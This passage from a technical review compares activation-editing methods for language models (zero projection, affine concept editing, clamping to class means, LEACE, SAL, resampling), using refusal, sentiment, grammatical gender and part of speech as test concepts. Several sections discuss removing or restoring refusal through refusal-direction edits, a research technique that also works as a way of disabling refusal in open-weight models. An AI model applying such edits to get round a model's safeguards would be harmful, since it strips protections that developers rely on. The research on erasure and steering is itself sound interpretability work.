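Adding δ alone, known as contrastive activation addition, gives the right result for an input that lacks the concept but overshoots for one that already has it. Zero projection followed by adding δ gives every input the same value along the concept direction, but that value is wrong. In this example, the edit is meant to restore the concept, yet the resulting value is lower than that of an ordinary input without the concept. Arditi and colleagues did restore refusal this way, which fits their observation that the baseline in their models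 was close to zero.

### Ten models and one collapse

Marshall and colleagues tested ACE on ten open-weight language models, using refusal as the behaviour. They computed the class means at the last token of the prompt, just before the reply begins, and applied the edit to all tokens at the output of a single layer near the middle of the network. Because they edited only one layer, later layers could still write along the direction. Another language model judged whether each reply was a refusal.

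On Llama 3 8B Instruct, a given level produced more consistent behaviour across the two kinds of prompt with ACE than with activation addition. However, levels slightly below 0 and slightly above 1 worked better than 0 and 1, so the class means did not quite mark the points where the behaviour was fully absent or fully present. Marshall and colleagues suggest that the direction may be flawed, or that removing the component does not remove all the information. In preliminary experiments, more sophisticated erasure methods, including LEACE, did not help and often made control worse.

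The argument about where an edit should put the activations rests mainly on results from Hermes Eagle RWKV v5. With zero projection, this model answered a prompt with a string of digits, punctuation marks and word fragments, but it answered the same prompt in ordinary sentences with ACE at level 0. Marshall and colleagues examined the activations and found that zero projection was too strong an intervention in this model, unlike in Llama 2.

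The evidence is thin because it comes from one model, with one printed prompt to illustrate the difference, and the researchers judged the size of the intervention by inspecting activation vectors by hand. They chose layers by looking at the results and found that editing a poorly chosen layer could also produce nonsense, so incoherent text does not reliably indicate a bad constant. Researchers could test this more convincingly by applying both edits at several layers, scoring the text's coherence on many prompts, and reporting how many standard deviations separate zero from the concept-absent mean at each layer.

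RWKV may also be unusually sensitive. It is a recurrent network, which carries earlier text forward in a state that it updates at every token, so a disturbance repeated at every token might build up in that state.

### Linear and affine edits in *COSMIC*

*COSMIC* mainly presents a method for choosing a direction. To test it, Siu and colleagues compared zero projection (which they group with activation addition as linear concept editing) with ACE, the affine edit, on several current chat models. Neither edit was better on every model. A large Llama model and a large Qwen model responded strongly to the linear edit, while two Gemma models responded better to the affine one. The researchers suggest that models may represent the behaviour in structurally different ways.

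The comparison cannot support that conclusion on its own, because the two edits differed in more than the constant. The linear edit acted at the input of every layer and after each attention and feed-forward module. The affine edit acted only at the input of the layer from which the direction came. The linear edit may have done better in some cases because later layers could not write the component back. The baseline may explain the cases where the affine edit did better, but so may the fact that editing one layer disturbs the network less. A test of the baseline alone would have to change only the constant and keep the direction, layers and token positions the same.

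The researchers also selected directions with only mild side effects on harmless prompts, as Arditi and colleagues had done. This tends to exclude directions with a baseline far from zero, where a measured constant would help most, so it is unsurprising that the methods did not differ significantly on three multiple-choice benchmarks. Such benchmarks would probably detect a collapse like RWKV's, but they are a poor test of smaller losses of coherence in long text.

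Siu and colleagues choose the direction whose edits make activations most similar to those of the opposite class, as measured by cosine similarity. This score depends on the origin, though they describe it as neutral between the linear and affine views. Adding the same vector to all activations changes the angles between them, which are measured from the origin. In the worked example, the two class means (6, 2) and (10, 2) have a cosine similarity of 0.99. After subtracting the dataset mean, they become (−2, 0) and (2, 0), with a cosine similarity of −1.

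*COSMIC* reports one result that counts against both views. In models with weak refusal behaviour, raising the level from 1 to 2 or 3 did not steadily strengthen the behaviour, as a linear or affine encoding should, and sometimes weakened it. This is a problem for ACE as a general method of control, but less so for clamping to a baseline, because a network can respond predictably between levels 0 and 1 even if it responds erratically at 2 and 3, which lie well beyond the concept-present mean. In the worked example, level 3 is a component of 18, eight standard deviations above that mean.

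### Concepts that are present or absent

An input either contains a request that a model would refuse or it does not. For a binary concept like this, the concept-absent mean represents absence, while the dataset mean usually represents partial presence. If a share p of the reference inputs have the concept, the dataset mean of the projection is m + p‖δ‖, where m is the concept-absent mean and ‖δ‖ is the difference between the concept-present and concept-absent means. Clamping to the dataset mean therefore sets the concept to level p.

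Researchers usually compute δ from balanced sets, such as the 180 training prompts of each kind in *COSMIC*. Clamping to the mean of such a set puts every input at level 0.5, so a later layer that switches on at level 0.4 would respond to every input as if the concept were present. If only 1% of the reference inputs contained the concept, the dataset mean in the worked example would be 6.04, almost the same as the concept-absent mean of 6. The objection to the dataset mean is therefore much weaker for a large sample of ordinary text in which the concept is rare than for a balanced labelled set.

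The farther apart the classes are, the more unusual level 0.5 is. In the worked example, the classes overlap slightly, so values near 8 do occur. If the concept-present mean were 16 instead of 10, the midpoint would be 11, five standard deviations from both means. Hardly any input would produce that value, so clamping to the average would be off-distribution in the same way as clamping to zero.

The one clear advantage of clamping to the dataset mean is that no other constant gives a smaller mean squared change over the whole dataset. In the worked example this change is 5, against 9 for the concept-absent mean. But the dataset mean gives a mean squared change of 5 for both classes, whereas the concept-absent mean gives only 1 for inputs without the concept and 17 for inputs with it. The concept-absent mean is preferable if the edited model should behave as it does on inputs that lack the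 concept, because those inputs need no change and the others have to move the full distance between the classes.

### Concepts with two values

Every French noun is masculine or feminine, so there are no genderless nouns to average over for a baseline. Marshall and colleagues acknowledge that, for refusal, one could call either side the null behaviour and carry out the same analysis. That choice at least has an intuitive answer for refusal, but it is arbitrary for grammatical gender. Clamping to either class mean would make the model treat every noun as having that gender, replacing the gender information with a constant value that is wrong for many nouns.

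The average projection of tokens with no gender of their own, such as commas in a French sentence, may be a poor baseline for removing gender from a noun. Nouns don't normally have the activation of a comma, and a value measured on commas may reflect other properties of commas as much as their lack of gender.

The remaining option is a value between the classes, such as the dataset mean or the midpoint of the two class means. These are the same when the classes are equally common, but otherwise they can have quite different effects. Suppose that 60% of nouns are masculine, that the masculine and feminine means are 6 and 10, and that each class follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. At the dataset mean, 7.6, the masculine curve is about five times as high as the feminine one. Masculine nouns are also 1.5 times as common, so a noun with that value has an 88% chance of being masculine.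 At the midpoint, 8, the curves are equally high, so the chance is 60%, the share of masculine nouns in the data.

A model with no information about a noun's gender should default to that 60%. If its later layers use the component as evidence in the way this calculation does, clamping to the midpoint produces this result, while clamping to the dataset mean makes the model far too confident. However, the later layers may not respond to an ambiguous value this way, and the midpoint may be a value that no noun produces. When the two classes of a binary concept are far apart along δ, no constant is both typical of the data and neutral between the classes, so a researcher has to choose one property or the other.

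### Sentiment as a graded concept

A text can be strongly positive, mildly positive or neutral, so the middle of the sentiment scale can be a value that the network often produces. The best-known study of a sentiment direction, *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2023), used GPT-2 and Pythia, two families of small language models. It applied five methods, including the difference in means, to positive and negative adjectives in short film reviews. The resulting directions were largely similar, with cosines between them ranging from 0.73 to 0.99 in the first layer of GPT-2 small.

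To see what lies between the extremes, the researchers projected words and word fragments from a large web corpus onto one of these directions, divided the range into 20 equal intervals and sampled 20 tokens from each. GPT-4 then labelled each token as positive, neutral or negative. Most tokens at one end were negative and most at the other were positive, with a wide range of neutral tokens between them. The labels received only a cursory human check, but the pattern suggests that many tokens fall in the middle, so a baseline there would be a value that many ordinary words produce.

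In a test on a single prompt, a positive film review, adding increasingly negative multiples of the direction also made GPT-2 small's continuations gradually more negative, while leaving them at least partly coherent. The model therefore seems to use intermediate values as well as produce them.

The dataset mean is a neutral point only if the dataset is neutral on average. A set of enthusiastic reviews would give a positive sentiment baseline. It is safer to average over neutral text or a broad corpus, in which most tokens express little sentiment.

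Clamping to the right value along the sentiment direction may still leave an unusual activation. Tigges and colleagues also found a direction for "valenced words", meaning words with an emotional charge, whether positive or negative. Suppose a neutral word has charge 0 and sentiment 0, a positive word has charge 1 and sentiment 1, and a negative word has charge 1 and sentiment −1. Clamping the positive word's sentiment to 0 leaves its charge at 1, a combination that none of the three words had. To resemble a neutral word, it would also need a lower charge.

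Tigges and colleagues ran their main removal experiment on Pythia-2.8b, using film reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. They kept only reviews that contained a comma and that the model classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100%. Removing the sentiment direction at every token and layer lowered accuracy to 62%, while removing random directions changed it by less than one percentage point. Guessing between two labels gives 50%, so the 38-point loss is 76% of the accuracy above chance.

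This result shows that the model relied on the direction, but it is not evidence for either zero or a baseline. The methods section defines ablation as replacing a component's output with zeros or with a dataset mean, and directional ablation as doing so along one direction only, so either constant fits the definition. Accuracy is also a poor measure of whether a constant is neutral. A model clamped to a strongly positive value might call every review positive, and its accuracy would then equal the share of positive reviews in the set. Reporting how often the edited model gave each answer would show whether the constant biased it towards one of them.

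A further experiment indirectly suggests that the constant was not far from normal at commas. When Tigges and colleagues removed the sentiment direction only at commas, accuracy fell by 18 points. When they instead replaced the whole activation at each comma with the layer's average comma activation, it fell by 19. The second edit removed far more information but used a typical value. If the first had used a badly off-distribution constant, it would probably have lowered accuracy by more than 18 points.

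The later study *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (2026) controls for the size of the edit. Removing a space of emotion directions lowered accuracy on a set of tweets by 9.33 points in a model with 0.5 billion parameters and by 9.67 points in one with 3 billion. Removing a random seven-dimensional space lowered it by 0.78 and 0.46 points, respectively. The study also uses random removals matched to the emotion removal in energy (how far they move the activations). This helps separate the loss of a concept from the effect of a large disturbance, but according to the study, matching the size does not match the direction or the effects on later layers. A matched random edit therefore cannot replace comparing two constants along the same direction.

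### Where the baseline is measured

The definition of the concept-absent mean does not specify which concept-free inputs to average. Other features can contribute to the component along r, so the mean may differ between questions about cooking and requests for computer code, even if neither contains the concept. The number of examples matters much less, since with 180 prompts and a standard deviation of 1, the standard error of the mean is about 0.07, negligible beside the distances in the worked example. Collecting more prompts will not correct the baseline if they differ systematically from the text on which the edit will run.

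The baseline also depends on the layer. In sentences such as "Don't doubt it", the word "doubt" has a negative sentiment value at first, but the value often becomes positive as later layers process the negation. Tigges and colleagues compared the first and tenth layers of GPT-2 small on 27 examples of negation. The value crossed to the other side of the mean in 78% to 100% of cases, depending on how they had found the direction. Labels attached to single words can therefore be right for an early layer and wrong for a late one, which would distort both δ and the baseline. An edit at one layer, like ACE, needs only one baseline, but an edit at every layer needs a separate one for each. Dang and Ngo have since tested an affine offset at the last layer.

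The choice of token position is probably the weakest part of current practice. Marshall and colleagues measure the baseline at the last token of the prompt and apply it to all tokens. Siu and colleagues compute a reference mean for each layer and each of the last five positions in the prompt, but they too select one of these means and apply it everywhere. The end of a prompt is often filled by formatting tokens that mark the start of the reply, so a value that is typical there may be unusual in the middle of a sentence.

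A baseline measured at the last token can be a worse replacement value than zero at other positions, even in a network where zero is far from the right value at the last token. If the last-token baseline is b and the true concept-absent mean at another position is q, the error there is |b − q| after clamping to b and |q| after zero projection. For a positive b, clamping is closer only if q is greater than b/2. If b is 6 and q is 1, clamping leaves the value five standard deviations too high, while zero projection leaves it one too low.

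A concept can be spread unevenly over a text. In the sentiment study, the models stored summaries of phrases at the commas and full stops that followed them, even though this punctuation expresses no sentiment. Tigges and colleagues gave Pythia-2.8b short stories about people who love or hate parties and replaced internal values with those from stories with the opposite sentiment, a form of resampling. With no irrelevant text after the phrase, replacing the values at the full stops had 0.29 times the effect of replacing those in the phrases. With 22 irrelevant tokens, it had 1.15 times the effect. The largest effect can thus shift from the emotional words to the punctuation as a text gets longer, and a mean taken over adjectives would not describe the values at the punctuation.

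One remedy, suggested by the use of an average comma activation for each layer, is to measure a separate baseline for each layer and each kind of token. This keeps the edited value closer to what the network normally produces there. It also requires more data and a decision about which tokens count as the same kind. Every comma in a given layer still receives the same component along the concept direction, whatever the sentence around it.

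## The case for linear erasure with LEACE

Zero projection and clamping both require a researcher to choose a value for the component along δ, and for a concept such as grammatical gender no value is clearly right. LEACE avoids this choice by defining a concept as absent when no linear classifier can detect it in the activations, and it makes the smallest edit that achieves this. The definition doesn't require examples that lack the concept, so it applies to part of speech as easily as to refusal.

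### Why equal class means hide a concept

Suppose a classifier computes one score per class from an activation x, s(x) = Ax + a, and training adjusts A and a to minimise a convex loss. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which is large when the classifier gives the correct class a low probability. If A is zero, every input gets the same scores. The concept is linearly guarded when no choice of A and a brings the expected loss below that of the best constant scores. *LEACE* proves that this holds exactly when all classes have the same mean activation.

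One half of the proof uses Jensen's inequality. For a convex loss, the average loss over a class is at least the loss at that class's average score. If class j has mean activation μⱼ, its average score is Aμⱼ + a. When every μⱼ equals the dataset mean μ, every class has the average score Aμ + a, so the classifier does no better than one that always outputs that score.

For the other half, suppose that no linear classifier beats the best constant under cross-entropy. Then the expected loss has a minimum at A = 0, where the output probabilities equal the class frequencies pⱼ, and its slope there must be zero. Let zⱼ be 1 for inputs in class j and 0 for all others. The slope with respect to the weights for class j is

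E[(pⱼ − zⱼ)x] = pⱼ(μ − μⱼ)

Since pⱼ is positive, μⱼ must equal μ. The same expression with its sign reversed is the covariance between x and zⱼ, so linear guardedness is also equivalent to zero covariance between the activation and the labels.

Here, "better than a constant guess" means a lower convex loss, not necessarily higher accuracy. Suppose a linear score is 0 for every input without the concept, while for inputs with it the score is 1 nine times in ten and −9 the tenth time. Both classes average 0, so a linear classifier trained on this score with a convex loss does no better than a constant guess. Yet a threshold of 0.5 would classify 95% of a balanced set correctly. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes the same point about AUROC, which measures how often a score ranks an input with the concept above one without it. In this example, the AUROC would be 0.9. The paper also notes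 that researchers estimate the means from a sample, so the guarantee covers that sample but may not hold for new data.

An edit that only shrinks the component along δ also provides no guardedness. If the edit halves the component, a new probe can double its weight on that component and recover the original scores. *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026) shows that the same holds for any invertible affine edit. A frozen layer can't adjust its weights, so halving the component would halve what the layer reads from it. In this respect, linear guardedness is stricter than a frozen network needs.

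### Which affine edits achieve it

An affine edit x' = Px + b moves the mean of class j to Pμⱼ + b. The new means coincide exactly when P sends every difference between two class means to zero. For a binary concept, this is the single condition Pδ = 0. For the 18 part-of-speech categories, the differences span at most 17 dimensions, and P must send all of them to zero.

Zero projection and both kinds of clamping along δ use the same matrix, P = I − rrᵀ, where I is the identity matrix. They differ only in b, so they also pass. The case for LEACE over them therefore depends on its second requirement, that the edit be as small as possible.

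Labels may not match the concept that the model uses. For example, labels for truth may reflect human misconceptions. EleutherAI therefore considers every linear predictor that predicts the label better than a constant guess, since the model may use any of them. A step along δ moves all of these predictors in the intended direction, and no other step of the same length guarantees as large a change. The proof is about adding a vector to the activation, but it gives some reason to prefer other edits along δ too, even when the labels are imperfect.

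### Deriving the smallest edit

Write x = μ + u, where u is the activation's deviation from the dataset mean. The edit changes x by (Pu − u) + (Pμ + b − μ). The first part averages zero and the second is the same for every input, so the mean squared change is

E‖x' − x‖² = E‖Pu − u‖² + ‖Pμ + b − μ‖²

Choosing b = μ − Pμ makes the second term zero and leaves the dataset mean unchanged. In the worked example, zero projection has a mean squared change of 69, of which 5 comes from the first term and 64 from moving the mean by eight units.

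To find P, LEACE first whitens the deviations, which means rescaling them so that their entries are uncorrelated and have variance 1. The whitened activation is y = Σ^(−1/2)u, and the difference in means becomes g = Σ^(−1/2)δ. The covariance between y and a binary label lies along g, so only the component of y along g has to go. An orthogonal projection removes it:

y' = y − g(gᵀy)/(gᵀg)

Multiplying by Σ^(1/2) undoes the whitening and turns g back into δ. After adding μ, the result is

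x' = x − δ · δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)/(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ)

No smaller edit works. If we rotate the whitened axes so that one of them lies along g, each entry of the original activation is a weighted sum of the whitened entries. In an edited entry, the weight on the g axis must be zero, or the entry would covary with the label. Since the whitened entries are uncorrelated, changing any other weight would only increase the mean squared change. The smallest edit therefore removes only the term along g.

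The same argument applies to any weighted sum of the activation's entries, so LEACE minimises the mean squared change in all of these sums at once, including those the next layer computes. This is probably the strongest point in its favour.

Guardedness determines which directions P must send to zero but not where the edited activations land. LEACE uses this freedom to keep more of the original variation than orthogonal projection does. Ravfogel and colleagues had defended orthogonal projection because it moves each activation to the nearest point in the nullspace. Their argument holds if the edited activation has to lie in that nullspace, but guardedness doesn't require this.

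### Predicting the component from the other coordinates

For a binary concept with an invertible covariance matrix, LEACE has a simpler description. Let t be the coordinate of the activation along δ, and let q hold its coordinates in the perpendicular directions. LEACE leaves q unchanged and replaces t with its best linear prediction from q:

t' = t̄ + βᵀ(q − q̄)

Here t̄ and q̄ are dataset means, and β holds the coefficients of a least-squares regression of t on q.

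The covariance between x and the reading wᵀx is Σw, which equals δ because w = Σ⁻¹δ. Since δ has no component along the coordinates in q, the reading is uncorrelated with each of them. The only weighted sum of t and q with this property, up to scale and a constant, is the residual t − βᵀq, the part of t that can't be predicted from q. LEACE sets this residual to its average value, which replaces t with its prediction from q.

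The prediction can't bring the concept back in a linearly readable form. The class means differ only along δ, so both classes have the same average q, and any linear prediction from q also has the same average in both. In the worked example, the regression slope is 0.5/1 = 0.5, which gives the sloping line that LEACE moved every input onto.

The regression also shows how much smaller LEACE's edit is than clamping to the dataset mean. Clamping's mean squared change is the whole variance of t, while LEACE's is the variance that q leaves unexplained. Since q has the same mean in both classes, a linear prediction from it cannot explain the gap between them, so LEACE can reduce the change by at most the within-class variance. In the example, the gap accounts for 4 of the variance of 5, so even perfect prediction within each class would only reduce the change from 5 to 4. If the gap were one unit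 instead of four, perfect prediction would reduce the change from 1.25 to 0.25. For a binary concept, LEACE can therefore shrink the edit by a larger proportion when the classes overlap heavily than when they are far apart.

The slope β equals the average slope within the classes, because the gap between the classes adds nothing to the covariance of t and q. LEACE sets t to the value expected from the input's other coordinates if a share p of the concept were present, where p is the fraction of inputs in the dataset that have the concept. Clamping to the dataset mean also produces this level of the concept on average.

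*LIBERTy* (2026), a benchmark for explanations of language models, uses LEACE only for detecting diseases from symptoms, arguing that the method requires a label of 0 to mean absence. It treats erasure as ill-defined for gender, where both labels describe something present. LEACE's derivation has no such requirement. Swapping the labels turns δ into −δ, but the edit stays the same because δ appears twice in both the numerator and the denominator. However, *LIBERTy* measures a concept's effect by comparing the model's predictions before and after erasure. For gender, it is unclear what the second prediction represents, because LEACE specifies only what a linear classifier can read from the edited activation, not what kind of person the activation should describe.

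### When simple projection is already the smallest edit

Gaintseva and colleagues showed that zero projection is the smallest guarding edit when the activations have mean zero and identity covariance, but weaker conditions are enough. The regression formula gives t' = 0 for every input when β and t̄ are both zero, which only requires the coordinate along δ to be uncorrelated with the perpendicular coordinates and to average zero over the dataset. The remaining coordinates can have any mean and any covariance with one another. If the coordinate along δ is uncorrelated with the others but its mean is not zero, LEACE is the same as clamping to the dataset mean. Centring the data is then enough to make zero projection optimal, without rescaling.

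The main experiments in *MidSteer* test concept switching, which subtracts twice the component that erasure would, reflecting the activation to the other side. Gaintseva and colleagues compared a plain reflection with one based on LEACE for turning horses into motorcycles in SDXL, an image generator. Both worked about equally well. The next table shows how much each altered images of other subjects, measured by Fréchet inception distance (lower means less change).

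| Subject of the image | Plain reflection | LEACE-based reflection |
|---|---|---|
| Cow | 42.7 | 25.2 |
| Pig | 18.9 | 12.6 |
| Dog | 28.6 | 20.8 |
| Legislator | 24.6 | 28.2 |

The LEACE version disturbed the three animals less and the legislator slightly more. On Llama 2 7B, a judge model scored from 0 to 10 how well four unrelated concepts were preserved after an edit meant to replace toxicity with helpfulness. The unedited model scored 8.46. With an edit five times as strong as erasure, plain steering scored 3.11 and the LEACE version scored 8.47. At three times the strength, both stayed within 0.01 of the unedited model's score. These results favour LEACE, but only for edits larger than erasure. The two methods also differ in both the mean they preserve and how they treat correlations.

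### Gender in BERT biographies

The first tests of LEACE, in 2023, used models that are now several generations old. In one, the researchers erased gender from BERT's final representation of short biographies, which a logistic regression classifier used to predict each person's profession. Accuracy fell from 79.3% to 77.3%. The gap between women and men in how often the classifier correctly predicted their profession, combined over all professions, fell from 0.198 to 0.084. The correlation between a profession's gap and its share of women fell from 0.867 to 0.392.

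When the researchers refitted the profession classifier on the edited representations, accuracy rose to 78.1%, but the gap returned to 0.158. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) had left a gap of 0.095 after retraining but lowered accuracy more, though the starting figures differed somewhat. LEACE's smaller edit thus preserved more of the information useful for predicting professions, but apparently also more of the information that lets the classifier treat men and women differently.

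Linear guardedness allows such a gap because it equalises the mean activations of men and women overall, whereas the fairness measure compares men and women within each profession. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* treats these as separate conditions, and they can conflict. Suppose that 20% of women and 2% of men are nurses, and a linear score averages 10 for nurses and 0 for everyone else, regardless of gender. The score then averages 2 for women and 0.2 for men, which violates guardedness. If a linear score still has different averages for nurses and others after the edit, its averages for men and women must differ among the nurses, among the others, or in both groups.

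*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) questions whether the smallest edit is the best one in such cases. Its method, SPLICE, keeps the guardedness condition and adds a requirement that the covariance between the activation and the task label, such as profession, stay unchanged. SPLICE may therefore move the activations further than LEACE does. It also requires knowing the task in advance, which is reasonable for a profession classifier but hard for a language model that people use for many purposes.

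*Where Do Multilingual Vision-Language Encoders Fail on Low-Resource Languages?* (2026) also supports the claim that LEACE can remove a concept from a final representation with little loss of performance. It used LEACE to erase the language of a text from models that match images with captions. A classifier's accuracy at identifying the language fell from at least 99% to chance, while success at finding the right caption changed by at most 1.5 percentage points. Removing the same number of random directions had about the same effect on caption retrieval, and INLP also had little effect, even when it removed 128 directions. These results suggest that retrieval made little use of the language directions, so they do not show that LEACE preserves performance better than cruder edits.

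In *The Medium Is Not the Message* (2025), erasing a concept made document embeddings more useful. The direction of greatest variation in embeddings of Swiss court summaries separated German texts from French ones. LEACE merged the two clusters, which helped because language was a nuisance when comparing documents by content. The gains were larger where the erased concept had dominated the embedding.

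### Repeating amnesic probing

INLP removed hundreds of directions from BERT in the original amnesic probing experiments, which made it hard to tell the effect of losing part-of-speech information from the effect of general damage. The *LEACE* paper repeated the test on BERT for coarse part of speech, editing one layer at a time and passing the result through the remaining layers. LEACE reduced the rank of the representation by 17, while INLP reduced it by 360 after 20 rounds and a classifier could still do better than always guessing the most common class.

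With LEACE, edits up to layer 8 changed BERT's word predictions only mildly, and the largest drop came at layer 11. With INLP, the largest effect came at layer 6. The researchers concluded that BERT's use of part of speech is concentrated in layer 11, even though linear probes detect it best in earlier layers.

In the original experiment, a fixed shift in the activations might have caused some of the damage. LEACE keeps the dataset mean, so such a shift at the edited layer cannot explain the drop at layer 11 in the new result. That drop is therefore better evidence that the model was using part-of-speech information. The comparison does not show how much of INLP's extra damage came from the shift, because INLP also removed about 20 times as many dimensions.

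A small effect in the early layers is harder to interpret, because BERT may not need part of speech there, or later layers may rebuild it. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) found such rebuilding after using LEACE to erase a continuous measure of an object's spatial extent, with the activations' covariance with that measure in place of δ. Within one attention sub-layer, linear probes could read the measure nearly as well as before the erasure. A single linear eraser that works perfectly at its own layer therefore guarantees little about the rest of the network.

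### Scrubbing part of speech from every layer

Concept scrubbing deals with this by applying LEACE at every layer. The *LEACE* paper tested it on LLaMA and Pythia, two families of language models, using about 4.2 million tokens to fit the erasers and another 4.2 million to evaluate them. An automatic tagger supplied the part-of-speech labels. The researchers edited the input to each transformer block just after normalisation, so the block received the edited values without a further rescaling that could have magnified the change.

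For comparison they used spectral attribute removal (SAL), which Shao, Ziser and Cohen introduced in *Gold Doesn't Always Glitter* (2022). SAL computes the covariance matrix between activations and labels, finds the directions that covary most with the labels, and projects them out orthogonally. For a binary concept and centred data, this is zero projection along δ. The version in the scrubbing experiment removes as many directions as linear guardedness requires.

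The results are in bits per byte, the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of text using the model's predictions. Lower is better. The last column gives the unigram baseline, which is the score from predicting tokens by their overall frequency alone.

| Model | Unedited | Random directions removed | LEACE | SAL | Unigram baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
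| LLaMA 13B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.84 | 3.26 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 4.17 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

LEACE did less damage than SAL in all seven models. In LLaMA 7B, LEACE raised the loss by 1.04 bits per byte, which roughly halves the probability the model gives to each byte, while SAL raised it by 2.55. The researchers concluded that SAL harms other useful features, and that using SAL alone would have led them to overestimate how much the models rely on part of speech.

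The gap does not show which feature of LEACE caused it. SAL has no term that restores the mean, and it ignores correlations between the directions it removes and the rest of the activation. The missing term would be harmless if the data were centred, as SAL's derivation assumes. A result from the original work suggests that this assumption mattered. When Shao and colleagues removed gender from word vectors, taking out one direction left a linear classifier's accuracy unchanged, and taking out two lowered it to 50.2%. One direction should be enough for a binary concept. If their data still had a large mean, the first direction may have captured mostly that mean, and the second most of the difference between the genders.

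Applying SAL's projection to the deviations from the dataset mean, then adding the mean back, would separate the two explanations. This third edit is clamping to the dataset mean for a concept with several directions. If it scored close to LEACE, the missing mean would explain most of SAL's damage. If it scored close to SAL, the correlations would explain most of the damage. The published table compares the equivalent of zero projection with LEACE but does not include this third edit.

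The random control is also weaker than it seems. In LLaMA 7B, 17 random directions out of 4,096 account for about 0.4% of an activation's squared length on average, and directions that separate nouns from verbs may account for far more. In Pythia 160M, 17 random directions out of 768 account for 2.2%, and removing them had a noticeable effect. Removing random directions with as much variance as the part-of-speech directions would show more clearly how much the model relies on the concept itself.

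### Scoring worse than word frequencies

After scrubbing with LEACE, three of the four Pythia models scored worse than the unigram baseline, which uses word frequencies but no context. Pythia 6.9B scored 3.57, against 2.66 for the baseline (lower is better). A model that had never represented part of speech could still have learned word frequencies and matched the baseline. Scrubbing therefore removed more than the concept, or the later layers process the altered activations poorly. Either way, the scrubbed model met the linear test at every layer but did not behave like a model without the concept.

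Some of this loss may follow from the definition of guardedness. Suppose "the" makes up 60% of determiners, and a linear score is 1 for "the" and 0 for every other word. The score averages 0.6 on determiners and 0 on nouns, so no linear score can have these values after the edit. A score could still be higher for "the" than for any other word, but only if it gave other determiners values below zero to bring the class average down. A layer trained to read the original score would then receive distorted values for individual words. A model that never learned about parts of speech should still be able to tell "the" from other words.

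A newly trained classifier can adapt to these distortions. *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) scrubbed syntactic relations from translation models and then trained linear classifiers on the encoder's final layer. The classifiers for syntax reached at most 9.7% accuracy, while those for translating single words did only slightly worse than before scrubbing. Most information about individual words was therefore still available to a classifier trained to find it. The scrubbed language models could not adapt in this way because their layers were frozen.

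The LLaMA models all stayed below their word-frequency baseline of 2.90, so the failure is not universal, though beating that baseline is a low standard for a language model. Larger LLaMA models did better than smaller ones before scrubbing but worse after it. They may depend more on part of speech, or the damage may build up over their greater number of layers. These results can't distinguish the two explanations.

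Numerical problems may also have contributed. In early experiments, scrubbing with LEACE made the activations in some models grow without limit until the output was no longer a number. SAL never caused this, because an orthogonal projection cannot lengthen a vector, whereas LEACE's slanted projection can lengthen an unusual one. Where the calculated total variance grew after the edit, the researchers blended LEACE with SAL's projection just enough to prevent the growth, so LEACE's figures in the table may describe a mixture of the two methods at some layers. The blend still guards the concept, because both matrices send the class-mean differences to zero, and so does any weighted average of them. The growth in variance probably came from errors in computing or inverting the covariance matrix, since in exact arithmetic LEACE can't increase the total variance of the data it was fitted to.

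### Why LEACE made steering worse

Marshall and colleagues found that LEACE often made their control of refusal worse, even though it removes the linear information with less change to the activations. This is some evidence against the view that the smallest edit is best, but their experiments were preliminary, and they reported no figures or details of how they fitted LEACE.

Their measure also gives higher scores to methods that produce the same behaviour on every prompt, which LEACE is not designed to do. Affine concept editing (ACE) gives every activation the same component along δ, while LEACE lets that component vary with the other coordinates. Keeping this natural variation is an advantage for erasure, but it makes uniform behaviour harder to achieve. In the worked example, inputs with second entries of 1 and 5 have first entries of 7.5 and 9.5 after LEACE, a difference of half the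 distance between the class means. If later layers respond mainly to the component along δ, they will treat these inputs differently even though neither value reveals the concept.

LEACE also needs much more data than clamping, because it requires the covariance of every pair of entries rather than a direction and one average along it. With a few hundred prompts and thousands of dimensions, the estimated covariance matrix has no inverse. A pseudoinverse avoids this problem, but it can put large weights on directions that happened to vary little in the sample. The reading wᵀx is then very noisy on new prompts, and the edit moves activations along δ by amounts unrelated to the concept. Gaintseva and colleagues used 50,000 samples for the covariance matrix and 1,000 for the covariance with the concept. If Marshall and colleagues fitted LEACE on a small set of prompts, poor estimates could explain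 much of the harm.

Token positions could cause a similar problem. If Marshall and colleagues fitted LEACE at the last token of the prompt, as they did ACE, it would have used correlations measured there to predict components at every other token. In the worked example, a token with a second entry of 22 would receive a first entry of 18, whereas clamping to the dataset mean would give it 8. If the same correlation doesn't hold at that token's position, 18 is far too high; otherwise it is reasonable. Clamping can also be wrong at other tokens, but its error doesn't grow as the other coordinates move away from their averages.

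A fairer test would fit the covariance on tens of thousands of tokens from all positions and set LEACE's target to the reading at the concept-absent mean. LEACE would then differ from ACE at level 0 only in its use of correlations.

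## The case against any fixed value

Zero projection and clamping give every input the same component along r, although this component varies across ordinary inputs. LEACE lets the component vary, but it moves every activation onto one sloping line. In the worked example, the ordinary activations of each class instead scatter around such a line with a variance of 0.75.

The objection to fixed values can therefore apply to the concept-absent mean as well as to zero. Among concept-absent inputs, a first entry of 6 is typical when the second entry is 2. But when the second entry is 5, the first entry averages 7.5 with a standard deviation of 0.87, so 6 is 1.7 standard deviations too low. Most alternatives let the component vary between inputs, but one keeps it constant and chooses the constant by its effect on the model's output.

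### Resampling from another input

Resampling replaces an input's component along r with that of another input x̃, drawn at random from the same dataset:

x' = x − r(rᵀx) + r(rᵀx̃)

If the draw is (5, 1), the input (11, 3) becomes (5, 3). Over the whole dataset, the first entry keeps its distribution, including its mean of 8 and variance of 5, so any later neuron that takes only this entry as input has the same average output as before. For example, if each class follows a bell curve, a neuron that computes max(0, x₁ − 9) has an average output of 0.54 both before and after resampling. Clamping x₁ to 6 or 8 makes the neuron output 0 on every input.

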